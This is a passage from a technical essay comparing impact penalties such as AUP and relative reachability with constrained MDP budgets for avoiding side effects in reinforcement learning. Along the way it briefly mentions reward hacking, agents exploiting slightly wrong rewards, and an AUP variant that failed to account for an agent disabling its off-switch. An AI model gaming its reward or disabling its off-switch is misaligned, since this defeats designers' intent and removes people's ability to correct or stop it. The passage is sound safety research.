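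The weight loses its advantage if the two rewards use different scales. Suppose someone multiplies the rewards for crossing the room by ten, so that the short route earns 100 and the detour 80. With a weight of 3, the robot compares 97 with 80 and breaks the vase. A budget of 0 still protects the vase, because the budget doesn't depend on the reward. Multiplying the reward by a positive number never changes the best policy in an ordinary MDP, so a designer used to this may not expect it to matter here.

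Turner and colleagues proved that the designer can correct for the change by multiplying the weight by the same number. With a weight of 30, the agent again spares the vase and can still make the omelette. This correction can fail when one weight has to serve both tasks. If the rewards for crossing the room were 30 times their original size, protecting the vase would require a weight above 60, and at that weight the omelette would no longer be worth making. The designer would first have to put the two rewards on a common scale.

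If the impact measure is rescaled so that every impact becomes ten times as large, the designer has to multiply the constraint's budget by ten or divide the penalty's weight by ten. AUP divides its impact measure by a scale, which corrects for the arbitrary size of the auxiliary rewards but not for the size of the task reward.

A budget can also get both tasks right if it covers them jointly. Suppose the robot is equally likely to receive either task and has an average budget of 0.5 across all its runs. It does best by using the whole budget on eggs, since a unit of impact earns 50 there and only 2 in the room. It then makes every omelette and spares every vase. This is the same averaging that let the robot in the building with two wings break every vase it met. To set the budget correctly, the designer must know how often each task comes up. With the same budget, if only 30% of the tasks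 were omelettes, the robot would use what was left over to break the vase on 29% of its trips across the room. If 70% were omelettes, it would make only 71% of them.

Setting a weight requires knowing how much reward a unit of impact is worth, while setting a budget requires knowing how much impact the tasks need. The impact measure doesn't provide either. A weight is more practical for an agent that will do many different tasks, provided that their rewards are comparable. A budget protects better when nobody can be sure that the reward is scaled correctly.

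Cautious tuning is also safer with a budget than with a weight. In the earlier example, a harmful shortcut earns 1 with an impact of 0.45, and a careful route earns 0.85 with an impact of 0.4. Lowering the weight from 2.3 to 2.2 takes the agent from doing nothing to taking the shortcut every time. If the designer instead raises an average budget from 0 to 0.01, the agent takes the shortcut on about 2% of runs, and its expected impact can't rise by more than 0.01. This gives the designer a chance to notice the harm while it is still rare. An average budget doesn't protect against a single catastrophe, however, because an impact of 100 with a probability of one in ten thousand also averages 0.01.

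An algorithm can also search for the weight, as the dual update does. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati adjust an AUP-style weight by a rule of the same form, raising it when an observed loss exceeds a target and lowering it otherwise. But they derived the rule from conformal decision theory, a method for controlling long-run error rates. The loss they control differs from the quantity they penalise, so their weight is not the multiplier for a limit on impact.

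### What a fixed weight cannot select

The two-route robot had to toss a coin to make the best use of its budget, and no fixed penalty multiplier made the coin toss its only best choice. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári (2020) used the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that knowing the right multiplier is enough to turn a CMDP into an ordinary MDP.

He compared the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy breaks even on average against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, but only the uniform strategy cannot be exploited by an opponent who adapts. Similarly, the coin toss is the only mixture of the two routes that uses exactly the budget, so it is the only one at which the dual update leaves the multiplier unchanged.

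The weight on the constraint (its Lagrange multiplier) therefore has to keep adjusting while the agent learns, and it matters whether the weight or the policy adjusts faster. Szepesvári simulated a problem with one state and two actions. When the weight adjusted faster than the policy, the policy settled on the right mixture, slowly and with some oscillation. When the weight adjusted more slowly, the policy kept swinging between the two pure choices. He observed that nearly all papers on CMDPs with two learning speeds adjust the weight more slowly, though he also had not seen a complete proof that adjusting it faster works. An impact penalty with a fixed weight is an extreme case of slow adjustment.

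This is a small loss for side effects, because few designers want a robot to decide at random whether to break a vase. Szepesvári noted that randomised decisions are hard to justify in many applications, because they raise questions of accountability and make behaviour difficult to reproduce or explain. But a designer who keeps the budget and rules out randomisation may face a very hard computation, since deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the limits of a CMDP is NP-hard.

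The proof turns a road map with $N$ towns into a CMDP. The agent earns a reward of 1 each time it leaves its home town, and two limits together fix its discounted total at the value it would get by returning home exactly every $N$ steps. A deterministic policy can achieve this only by visiting every town once on each round trip. Finding such a tour is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, and no known method solves it quickly in every case. This difficulty doesn't arise when the penalty weight is fixed, because standard methods can then find a deterministic policy that is optimal for the combined reward.

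However, an impact penalty cannot produce some behaviours, such as taking the careful route, at any weight. An average impact budget of 0.4 fails too, because the agent can take the shortcut on 89% of its runs and do nothing on the rest, for an average reward of 0.89 instead of the careful route's 0.85. A limit of 0.4 on every run does produce the careful route, because the shortcut has an impact of 0.45 and idle runs can't offset this. But the designer would have to set the limit between 0.4 and 0.45, which takes precise knowledge of the task.

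### What one reward function can express

These examples raise the question of which goals a designer can express as a single reward for each state and action. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximising the expected total of one reward signal captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. Szepesvári concluded that the hypothesis looks too restrictive for problems with limits on expected totals, because some CMDPs have no equivalent ordinary MDP with the same states and actions.

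Skalse and Abate (2024) proved a more general result in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. Whether a reward function can express a task depends on what it means to express one. If a task is just one deterministic policy that the designer wants, some reward function always makes it optimal. Skalse and Abate set a stricter requirement, that the reward rank all policies in the designer's order of preference. Training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the mediocre policies that training does find.

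They proved that, by this standard, a single reward can combine several objectives only if some fixed weighted sum of those objectives gives the same ranking. This excludes almost all constraints. For example, a constraint might rank policies over the safety limit by how close they come to meeting it, and policies within the limit by their return. A single reward can express that rule only in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the limit or when safety and reward always agree.

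The two routes show why. As the probability $p$ of going fast rises from 0 to 0.5, the policy earns more and stays within its budget, so its rank should rise. Beyond 0.5 the policy breaks the limit, so its rank should fall. But any single reward gives each route one number, so the value of a mixture is linear in $p$ and can't rise until 0.5 and then fall.

With $c_{AUP}$ as the cost, the penalised problem has a weighted sum of reward and cost as its objective, so a single reward function can express it. Usually, no single reward function can express the constrained problem, which sets a budget for the same cost.

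A weaker definition of a task leads to a similar answer. Skalse and Abate report a result by Shuwa Miura, who defined a task as a set of acceptable policies and a set of unacceptable ones. A CMDP expresses the task if exactly the acceptable policies meet its limits, and a reward expresses it if exactly the acceptable policies are optimal. Miura showed that CMDPs can express strictly more tasks than rewards can. In the two-route problem, for example, a budget of 0.5 allows only the mixtures with $p$ up to 0.5. A reward that made all those mixtures equally good would have to be constant in $p$, so it would make every other mixture equally good too.

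A fixed penalty is also indifferent to risk. It penalises a 1% chance of an impact of 100 as much as a certain impact of 1. Skalse and Abate proved that, when the discount factor is at least 0.5, no reward over the same states and actions can penalise the gamble more in the way that exponential utility does. Two reward functions that rank all conceivable runs in the same order produce returns that differ only by a constant and a positive multiple, and neither change makes an agent more cautious.

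One exception is an environment shaped like a tree, where no state can occur twice before a run ends. Each state then identifies the full history that led to it, so the designer can assign any value to a finished run. Including the agent's past costs in its state gives the designer some of the same freedom. All these limits hold only for a fixed set of states, and adding information to the state loosens them.

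Letting the reward change over time also makes it possible to express more goals. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) studies a large class of goals that includes CMDPs and confirms that stationary rewards cannot express all of them. It recasts these problems as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other keeps changing the reward, much as the dual update keeps changing the penalty weight. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues) aims to specify completely the conditions that goals must meet for Sutton's hypothesis to hold. Together, these results imply that the hypothesis holds for some goals but fails for others, including many safety constraints.

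### The same rule in a different building

Impact measures also depend on what the agent could do, as well as on what it does, a property assumed in the derivation for AUP. Skalse and Abate call such goals modal, after the philosophical distinction between what is the case and what could be. Their main example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state, which the agent can obey without ever going back. They describe the work on relative reachability, future tasks and AUP as research on modal goals.

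A modal task has a reward that depends on the environment's transition function $P$ as well as on the state and action, written $r(s,a,P)$. In any one environment, some ordinary reward function ranks all policies the same way as the modal reward. But no single ordinary reward function does this in every environment, unless the dependence on $P$ makes no real difference.

The equivalence between AUP and a CMDP holds for only one environment at a time. Suppose two buildings have the same floor plan, but the store-room door locks behind the robot only in the second. Entering the store room is the same action in the same state, but an unreachability measure gives it a cost of 0 in the first building and 1 in the second. If an engineer reuses a table of the first building's costs in the second, the robot can lock itself in without exceeding any budget.

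Skalse and Abate argue that an equivalent reward for each environment isn't good enough, because someone would have to work out by hand which states allow a return, and RL is meant to handle environments that nobody has mapped. This argument is strong against hand-written costs but weaker against AUP, whose agent can learn its auxiliary Q-values by trial and error. However, that version of AUP failed to account for the delayed effect of disabling the agent's off-switch.

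They also suggest a reason to use modal rules in ordinary safety engineering. A simulator may understate danger, so an agent trained in one may do better if it avoids states from which it could quickly become unsafe, as well as the unsafe states themselves. An engineer could do this with existing tools by recomputing an impact measure in each new environment and giving the resulting costs to any CMDP algorithm. The algorithm would enforce the limit, while the impact measure would adapt the costs to the new environment.

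## Who says what counts as harm?

Safe RL starts from a list of harms that somebody has to write. An engineer can recompute an impact measure in every building instead of writing out each building's costs by hand, but somebody still has to decide which changes the measure compares.

### A wrong reward or a weak learner

*AI Safety Gridworlds* separates faults in the reward from faults in the learning by giving each test environment two functions. The agent learns from the reward function. The performance function, which the agent never sees, scores how well the agent does what the designer wants. An environment poses a robustness problem if the two functions are identical and a specification problem if they differ. Side effects are classed as a specification problem, and safe exploration is classed as a robustness problem.

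In the box grid, the agent earns 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 at every step. The performance function also subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. In the test of safe exploration, a robot has to cross an island without touching the water, which would break it. The robot can read its distance from the nearest water, and this distance must stay above zero even while the robot is learning.

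The researchers trained two standard deep RL algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment. In the box grid, both earned high rewards and ignored whether the box could still be moved back. On the island, both learned to reach the goal, but only after entering the water more than 100 times. Training reduces falls into the water because a robot that falls in never collects its reward of 50, whereas cornering the box doesn't reduce the agent's reward. The researchers concluded that specification should probably have priority in safety research, because agents have an incentive to overcome robustness problems but not to correct a faulty reward.

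This argument concerns incentives and gives little indication of how much damage each problem causes. On a real island, the robot would have ruined a hundred robots while learning to stay dry, and its eventual success would not repair them. The classification is also incomplete, because safe exploration needs some specification too. The designer wants the robot to stay dry throughout training, but the two functions are identical on the island and neither counts the falls along the way. The researchers therefore had to state this requirement as a separate constraint and count the falls separately.

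If their oracle's optimal policy would still cause a harm, Lindner and colleagues count that harm as a fault in the reward. The same test works for a constrained MDP if the oracle solves the constrained problem.

| Harm | Does it survive a perfect optimiser? |
|---|---|
| A robot with a correct reward tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet while learning | No |
| A robot breaks a vase that its reward omits | Yes |
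| The two-route robot breaks a vase on half of its runs, within a budget of 0.5 | Yes |

A complete list of harms is not enough. In the last row, the designer listed the harm but still got the specification wrong because the budget was too loose.

Some side effects come from missing knowledge. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a vehicle that correctly avoided obstacles but lacked the information that it could edge forward to scare off birds in its way and then drive on. Its developers later added that information. An oracle that knew how birds behave would have found the solution without any change to the reward, so this case fails Lindner and colleagues' test. The same article notes that users may accept a side effect once they learn it is unavoidable, and it does not class such cases as value alignment problems.

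### A constraint that breaks the vase

Turner and colleagues object that designers may miss some constraints, and that safe RL with a wrong objective can converge to an arbitrarily bad policy. A small CMDP is enough to test this objection. Its cost function counts collisions with people, but its designer forgot to include a cost for breaking the vase.

| Route | Return | Expected collisions | Vase |
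|---|---|---|---|
| Busy corridor | 10 | 0.4 | Intact |
| Through the room with the vase | 9 | 0 | Broken |
| Around the building | 7 | 0 | Intact |

With a budget of 0.4 or more, the robot takes the corridor and the vase survives. With a budget of 0, it goes through the room and always breaks the vase. In between, it mixes the two routes, and the chance of a broken vase is $1 - 2.5d$ for a budget of $d$. Lowering the budget from 0.4 towards 0 therefore makes people safer but the vase more likely to break, even with a perfect algorithm.

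The objection is therefore sound, but it applies to the cost function, not to the constrained method. If the designer adds a second cost for the vase, also with a budget of 0, the robot goes around the building. "Arbitrarily bad" is also too strong for harms on the list. With a collision budget of 0, an optimal policy never hits anyone, however badly the designer wrote the reward. An impact penalty gives no such assurance, since a large enough mistake in the reward can outweigh it.

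*AI Safety Gridworlds* calls explicit lists of constraints "labor-intensive and brittle". Several groups have tried other ways of getting the missing constraints from people.

### Asking before changing anything

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that asks its user which changes are acceptable. Its state consists of features, such as the position of each box and the cleanliness of each carpet. The robot may change free features and must never change locked ones. It treats every unknown feature as locked until the user says otherwise.

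The robot plans with the linear programme for visit frequencies, plus one condition:

$$x(s,a) = 0 \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value.}$$

This is a CMDP with a cost of 1 in each such state and a budget of 0. Forgetting the vase no longer puts it at risk, because a forgotten feature counts as unknown. But this approach is extremely cautious. If ice melts in the room and nobody has declared it free, the robot cannot satisfy the condition unless it can keep the ice frozen.

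Asking about every feature would exhaust the user, so the robot first works out which answers could affect its plan. In Zhang and colleagues' example, it has to reach a switch. The quickest path dirties a carpet. The next two require moving a box and opening a door, and a slower one requires only opening the door. The algorithm finds the best path with nothing locked, locks the features that this path would change, and plans again until no new features appear. It ends with four relevant features: the carpet, the door and two boxes. A third box and another door are irrelevant because no optimal plan would change them, whatever the user said.

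The robot may still have more relevant features than it can ask about. It then chooses the set of questions with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the return it loses by not asking the best questions. In an example with one box, the carpet path has a return of 10, the path that needs the box and the door 8, the path that needs only the door 5, and a path that changes nothing 0. The robot may ask about two features.

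| Robot asks about | Worst case for that choice | Return with the best questions | Return with these questions | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | Only the box and door are free | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Carpet and box | Only the box and door are free | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Box and door | Only the carpet is free | 10 | 0 | 10 |

It asks about the carpet and the door. Permission to move the box is worthless without permission to open the door.

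Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a 6-by-6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets and one round of questions before the robot moved. Their algorithm always found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, which soon became too slow as the number of questions grew. A simpler greedy method did nearly as well when the robot could ask very few questions, and even random questions worked when it could ask about almost everything. The algorithm's advantage was largest with four questions and ten relevant carpets. A 2020 sequel by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, considers robots that start without a safe plan, and aims to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

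The designer has to list features instead of harms, which is easier because a feature can be listed before anyone has decided whether it matters. But the robot can't ask about the vase if its state doesn't record it. The method also needs a complete model of the environment and a user who knows the answers.

### Reading the room

People leave evidence of their preferences in the places where they live. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that a vase in a busy room is unlikely to stay intact by accident. Suppose someone has crossed the room ten times. If that person didn't care about the vase and had a 30% chance of breaking it on each crossing, it would survive all ten with probability $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. If a careful person never breaks the vase, and the robot initially considered care and indifference equally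 likely, the robot should now be about 97% confident that the person cares.

The full method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. The robot sees no behaviour, only the state $s_0$ in which it starts work. It assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting for $T$ steps and that her reward is a weighted sum of features, $\theta^\top f(s)$. It also assumes that she usually chooses well when the stakes are high and acts almost at random when they are low. It then looks for the weights that make the observed state most likely, summed over every possible past:

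$$\theta_{\text{Alice}} = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{\text{pasts } \tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

The robot adds Alice's inferred reward to the stated one, with a weight $w$ on the latter:

$$r_{\text{final}}(s) = \theta_{\text{Alice}}^\top f(s) + w\, r(s)$$

Shah and colleagues compared their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), with the stated reward alone, a penalty on any change in the features, and relative reachability with an inaction baseline.

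| Environment | Stated reward | Penalty on changed features | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's path | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Moving toy train | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Apples to harvest, no stated reward | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Train needs a battery, reward mentions it | Pass | Only with a small weight | Only with a small weight | Pass |
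| Train needs a battery, reward omits it | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Vase far from Alice's path | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |

In the battery rows, the train stops after ten steps unless it gets a fresh battery. One of the two batteries is gone and the train is still running, so RLSP infers that Alice wants it to run, and the robot delivers the second battery. Both penalties lack this inference and count using up a battery as damage.

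RLSP fails the last test because Alice never had a reason to go near the vase. The vase was equally likely to survive whether or not she cared about it, so its survival doesn't show whether she did. RLSP passes if the robot doesn't know where Alice started, but only because the robot then also considers pasts in which her route led by the vase and it could have broken.

The assumed length of Alice's history also matters. If the robot thinks she has been acting for longer than she has, it still learns what to avoid, since a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence that she avoids breaking it. But it learns less about what to do, because two apples picked in 100 steps suggest that she didn't much want apples.

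These are small worlds with hand-written features and known dynamics, and Shah and colleagues tuned the trade-off weight for every method they compared. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-written features with learned ones and trained a network to simulate human actions backwards in time. In the MuJoCo physics simulator, the algorithm reproduced a specific skill from a single state. This is evidence that the inference can scale, though copying a skill is a different task from avoiding side effects.

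A deeper limit is that people value things they have not brought about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which is there in spite of human action, so RLSP would not infer that anyone wants it. The reverse error is also possible. If a lift has been broken for years because the residents can't afford to repair it, a robot that doesn't model their finances will conclude that they don't mind using the stairs.

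### Learning how bad a side effect is

People often notice a side effect only once a system is in use. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, let the agent learn a penalty at that stage, from human feedback or from its own exploration. The task keeps priority. The designer sets a slack $\zeta$, the largest loss of return that the agent may accept in order to do less damage:

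$$\min_\pi J_c(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le \zeta$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the task alone. This is a CMDP with the objective and the constraint swapped. The robot's fast route earns 10 and its slow route earns 8, so a slack of 1 requires an average return of at least 9. The least harmful policy that achieves this chooses between the routes by coin toss, as did the policy produced by a cost budget of 0.5.

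Slack handles the vase and the omelette much as a fixed weight does. With a slack of 3, the robot gives up 2 units of reward to spare the vase, but the cook can't give up 50, so the cook has to make the omelette on at least 94% of runs. Like a fixed weight, a fixed slack stops working if someone multiplies the rewards for one task by ten.

Saisubramanian and colleagues found that different kinds of feedback from people introduced different biases into what the agent identified as a side effect. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) adds that changing the environment can be a remedy that doesn't require a better reward. In its example, an agent dirties a rug by pushing a box over it.

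A cost attached to single actions cannot capture every such complaint. A user might forgive a car for splashing through one puddle but object if it did so all the way to work. The car's navigation state doesn't record how many puddles it has hit, so a cost $c(s,a)$ on that state can't depend on whether a splash is the first or the twentieth. Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (2023), collect whole runs that a person or another judge has labelled as harmless, mild or severe. From these they learn a finite state controller, a small machine that moves between a few internal nodes as events occur and predicts the label at the end of the run. Adding the current node to the agent's state gives it a summary of the run so far. A linear programme then maximises the return, subject to limits on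 each category of side effect and a slack on task performance.

They tested the method on two 15-by-15 grids. In one, an agent pushes a box to a goal and causes severe harm if it dirties more than a quarter of a rug. In the other, a car causes severe harm if it drives fast through puddles near pedestrians. The controller correctly classified 91% of unseen box-pushing runs with eight nodes and 75 labelled runs, and 89% of unseen car runs with seven nodes and 300 labelled runs. The table shows the share of 10,000 simulated runs with severe side effects when the agent could give up 20% of its task performance.

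| Method | Box pushing | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 95% | 100% |
| 2020 slack method, learned penalties | 95% | 99% |
| 2020 slack method, perfect knowledge of single-action harms | 95% | 99% |
| Controller and CMDP | 0% | 0% |

One problem with the older method is that it divides the total slack between states, giving each one $(1-\gamma)\zeta$. In a smaller test with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a slack of 5, the agent could have protected the rug by wrapping the box, at a loss of 5, but it was allowed to lose only 0.05 in any state. The CMDP could use the whole slack at once, but with a slack of 15% it found no solution to the larger box-pushing problem. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 2020 method, which makes the criticism of it more credible.

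In *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024) extended the slack approach to groups of agents and reported that agents did better when they coordinated.

All of this relies on labels, and labelling severe harm requires a run in which severe harm occurred. Srivastava and colleagues gathered their labels in simulation, with an agent that sometimes acted at random. They also specified the events that the controller could register, such as high speed or a pedestrian near a puddle. If "broken vase" is not among the events and no other event indicates the breakage, the controller cannot learn to predict it, however much labelling is done.

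### Inferring limits from demonstrations

People can also show an agent what to avoid without labelling anything. Suppose the agent knows a person's reward, and the person has taken the slow route, worth 8, five times in a row although the fast one is worth 10. Under the noisy model of choice that RLSP uses, someone free to take either route would choose the slow one with probability $1/(1+e^2)$, or about 12%, and would do so five times in a row with a probability of about 1 in 42,000. If a constraint forbids the fast route, the person is certain to take the slow one every time, so a constraint explains the choices far better. Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry worked on this kind of inference in 2020.

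In 2023, a team led by David Lindner studied the case where the agent doesn't know the person's reward. Expected costs are linear, so if two demonstrated policies each stay within a budget, any mixture of them does too, whatever the costs and budgets are. The agent can therefore treat every mixture of safe demonstrations as safe without learning what the harm was.

Both kinds of inference are limited in situations the examples don't cover. The five slow trips don't reveal whether the person was avoiding a vase or a wet floor, and the two explanations imply different routes once somebody moves the vase. An agent that only mixes demonstrations avoids acting on the wrong explanation, but it can't certify that any behaviour outside those mixtures is safe.

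### Values inside the measure

Impact measures also need human judgement, though less obviously. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant, with a reward for production and a penalty on the mass of waste. Suppose two reactions each produce 10 units of the product, but one releases 1 kilogram of toxic waste and the other releases 3 kilograms of oxygen. With a weight of $\beta$ per kilogram, the toxic reaction is worth $10 - \beta$ and the clean one $10 - 3\beta$. The system chooses the toxic reaction at every weight between 0 and 10, and shuts the plant down above that. A CMDP with toxic waste as its cost and a budget of 0 would choose the clean reaction, so a short list of harms works better here than a measure that treats all waste alike.

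The same measure would discourage the plant from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, because that is also a change. Lindner and colleagues note that a designer could build such preferences into the value functions that a value-difference measure compares. The designer would then have to get those functions right across all states, which was the original problem.

The list of features also matters. In Shah and colleagues' toy-train test, the penalty on changed features made the robot break the train immediately, because the train's position was a feature and a broken train stops moving. Without that feature, the penalty would not have given the robot a reason to break it. Relative reachability also depends on how finely the designer describes each object, even though it doesn't compare features directly. Suppose the state records whether a vase is whole, whether a figurine is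 whole, and which of nine places the figurine occupies if it is unbroken. That makes 20 states. With no discounting, and a robot that can move the figurine freely, breaking the vase puts 10 states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, while breaking the figurine puts 18 out of reach, for a penalty of 0.9. The penalty for the figurine is higher because the designer chose to record its position.

Random auxiliary goals don't avoid this, because the program draws them over the same states. They also concern only the agent's own abilities, so AUP can fail to penalize polluting a river downstream. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues therefore argue that an agent has to consider its effects on others explicitly. In a planning setting, Klassen and colleagues define negative side effects by how they affect other agents' agency. Both approaches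 require somebody to decide who the others are and whose loss counts for more.

### Can a measure be neutral?

A value-neutral measure would be attractive because nobody would have to describe human values before using it. Critics on alignment forums have doubted that any measure could ignore human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do something useful. One difficulty is that a neutral measure can't distinguish between two outcomes that differ only in how much people mind them, so it must permit both or discourage both.

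Defenders can reply that the measure doesn't have to sort good changes from bad ones. Turner and colleagues describe reward design as a repeated game, in which designers supply a reward, watch what the agent does and correct the reward. The agent only has to avoid changes that would make the correction useless, such as wrecking equipment that the corrected task will need. On this view people still say what counts as harm, but they can say it later, which is much less demanding than having to know their values in advance. The reply works better for a broken machine than for a poisoned river, where the damage is done before anyone can correct the reward.

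Even this modest aim depends on the state of the world. Shah and colleagues explain that an inaction baseline is appealing if we assume, as Amodei and colleagues also did, that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Lindner and colleagues likewise describe a penalty on large changes as a coarse approximation to what people want from the environment. If so, the measure's only information about human values comes from the status quo. That works well in a tidy house, but if the house is on fire, a strong enough penalty would give a robot reason to leave things as they are.

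An agent that knew what people wanted would not need an impact measure, which is the basis for the charge that such measures are unhelpful. *AI Safety Gridworlds* notes that a learned reward that matched the performance function would remove the specification problem. But the paper also warns that current reward learning methods need too much data, and that agents can exploit a reward that is only slightly wrong. While these problems remain, a crude impact measure can protect things the learned reward has missed. Krakovna said in her AXRP interview that avoiding side effects may require less than all of human values but probably requires some of them, which seems about right.

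Lindner and colleagues suggest that the system could treat a large impact penalty as a signal to consult the designer, instead of subtracting it from the reward. At the plant, a high reading for either reaction would lead to a question about what the waste contains, and a person could approve the oxygen and forbid the poison. The measure would only have to detect that a change was large. However, its threshold would still have to be low enough to catch the single kilogram of toxic waste, and at that threshold the system would also consult the designer about a good deal of oxygen.

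## How much do the two literatures cite each other?

An AUP penalty can serve as the cost function in a CMDP, so people who study one have good reason to read about the other. Reference lists offer a way to check whether they do.

### One paper in two parts

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* covers both side effects and safe exploration, but puts them in different groups when it sorts accidents into three by what went wrong in the design. In the first group, the objective is wrong, so the system would cause harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. This group includes side effects and reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. In the second group, the designer can judge behaviour correctly, but it isn't practical to do so often enough. In the third, the objective is right, but the system decides badly because its data or its model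 is poor. This group includes safe exploration and the problem of coping with situations that differ from training.

Amodei and colleagues cite 12 works in their section on side effects and 17 in their section on safe exploration, and no work appears in both. For side effects, they cite Armstrong's 2012 forum post, McCarthy and Hayes on the frame problem, and papers on empowerment, on robots that cooperate with people, and on switching agents off. For safe exploration, they refer readers to two reviews, one by García and Fernández and one by Martin Pecka and Tomas Svoboda, and cite Moldovan and Abbeel, Turchetta and colleagues, and a paper on CVaR. They call safe exploration "arguably the most studied" of their problems and say that less earlier work exists on side effects. They cite Weld and Etzioni's 1994 proposal only near the end of the paper, in a list of other calls for safety research.

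The two parts are less separate than these lists suggest. Four of the 12 works cited in the side-effects part come from control theory and operations research, two on reachability analysis and two on MDPs with uncertain transition probabilities. Amodei and colleagues cited them because doing nothing can be a poor baseline, for instance when a robot stops moving while carrying a heavy box. They suggested starting from a policy known to be safe and improving on it. In the other part, they suggested letting an agent explore only where a trusted policy could still recover. Both ideas require a safe policy, but the paper doesn't connect them.

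The problem that nobody can list every harm also appears in both parts. Engineers can program a helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, which works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. An agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation could fail in too many ways for designers to list. The same worry motivates impact measures, but here it appears under safe exploration, where the reward is assumed to be correct.

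The side-effects section of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes a constrained problem without naming it. It says that a designer who asks for a task often means the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", and it mentions giving the agent a limited budget of impact. Anyone who had worked with constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) would recognise the idea, but the paper's 170 references include nothing by Eitan Altman, who wrote a book on CMDPs.

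### What later papers on impact measures cite

The table below counts references in the two parts of *Concrete Problems* and in three later papers. The third column covers constrained MDPs, safe exploration, risk-sensitive control, reachability analysis and related methods for keeping a system safe when its behaviour is uncertain.

| Reference list | Works cited | From safe RL and related control | Cites Altman? | Cites García and Fernández? |
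|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, side effects | 12 | 4 | No | No |
| Amodei and colleagues, safe exploration | 17 | 9 | No | Yes |
| Krakovna and colleagues on relative reachability | 36 | 12 | No | Yes |
| Turner and colleagues on AUP | 27 | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Overman and Bayati | 40 | 0 | No | No |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Krakovna's and Turner's teams both cite a paper on human intervention by William Saunders and colleagues that has "safe reinforcement learning" in its title. Turner's team also cites a paper on planning with uncertain rewards. Counting these papers would raise the total to 13 for Krakovna's team and 9 for Turner's.

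On either count, the suspicion is wrong about two of the three later papers. Safe RL and neighbouring fields account for a third of the references in the relative reachability paper and about a quarter of those in the AUP paper. These references come mostly from one part of the field, though. The four works both papers cite are the two reviews, Moldovan and Abbeel's paper, and *Leave no Trace*. The last two are about keeping the agent able to return to earlier states. Neither paper cites *Constrained Policy Optimization*, which had appeared in 2017.

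Krakovna and colleagues took a requirement from safe exploration methods, that the starting state must stay reachable, turned it into a penalty and tested it against their own measure in the three grids. They set other methods aside, arguing that penalising risk does not protect anything the reward leaves out, and that explicit constraints tend to suit a single task and need a lot of human input.

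Turner and colleagues dismiss safe RL in three sentences, though a citation count doesn't distinguish this from an experiment. In the first, they write that the field concentrates on irrecoverable mistakes during training, citing, among other works, García and Fernández's survey, whose own definition of the field also covers deployed agents. In the third, they write that AUP should be compatible with safe RL techniques, but they don't try to combine them.

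The missing citations matter most in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, which cites two papers by Krakovna and her co-authors and three by Turner and his, but nothing from safe RL. In it, Overman and Bayati write that AUP is limited because it offers no principled way to choose a weight that meets a safety target. CMDP researchers have long adjusted a multiplier for that purpose, and Overman and Bayati's own rule has the same form as the dual update. The omission may not have weakened their method much, since conformal decision theory gave them a guarantee that needs no assumptions about which situations the agent will meet. But their readers don't learn that another field has worked on the same problem for decades.

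### What safe RL surveys cite

García and Fernández published their survey in August 2015, ten months before *Concrete Problems* appeared, so they could not have cited it or anything by Krakovna or Turner on impact. They could have cited Armstrong's 2012 forum post but did not, which is unsurprising for a journal survey. They left out impact measures mostly because they were writing too early. They did allow for harm to the surroundings, warning that random exploration may damage or injure the agent, the learning system or "external entities", which would include a vase.

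Wachi and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems* in the introduction to their 2024 survey, but only to support the statement that safety is essential when people apply RL to real problems. Their main table sorts 45 works by type of constraint, and none is about impact measures. This is partly because the survey covers only constrained methods, and researchers have nearly always written impact measures as penalties. Its short list of other formulations does include Moldovan and Abbeel's condition about returning home, and safety rules written in formal or natural language.

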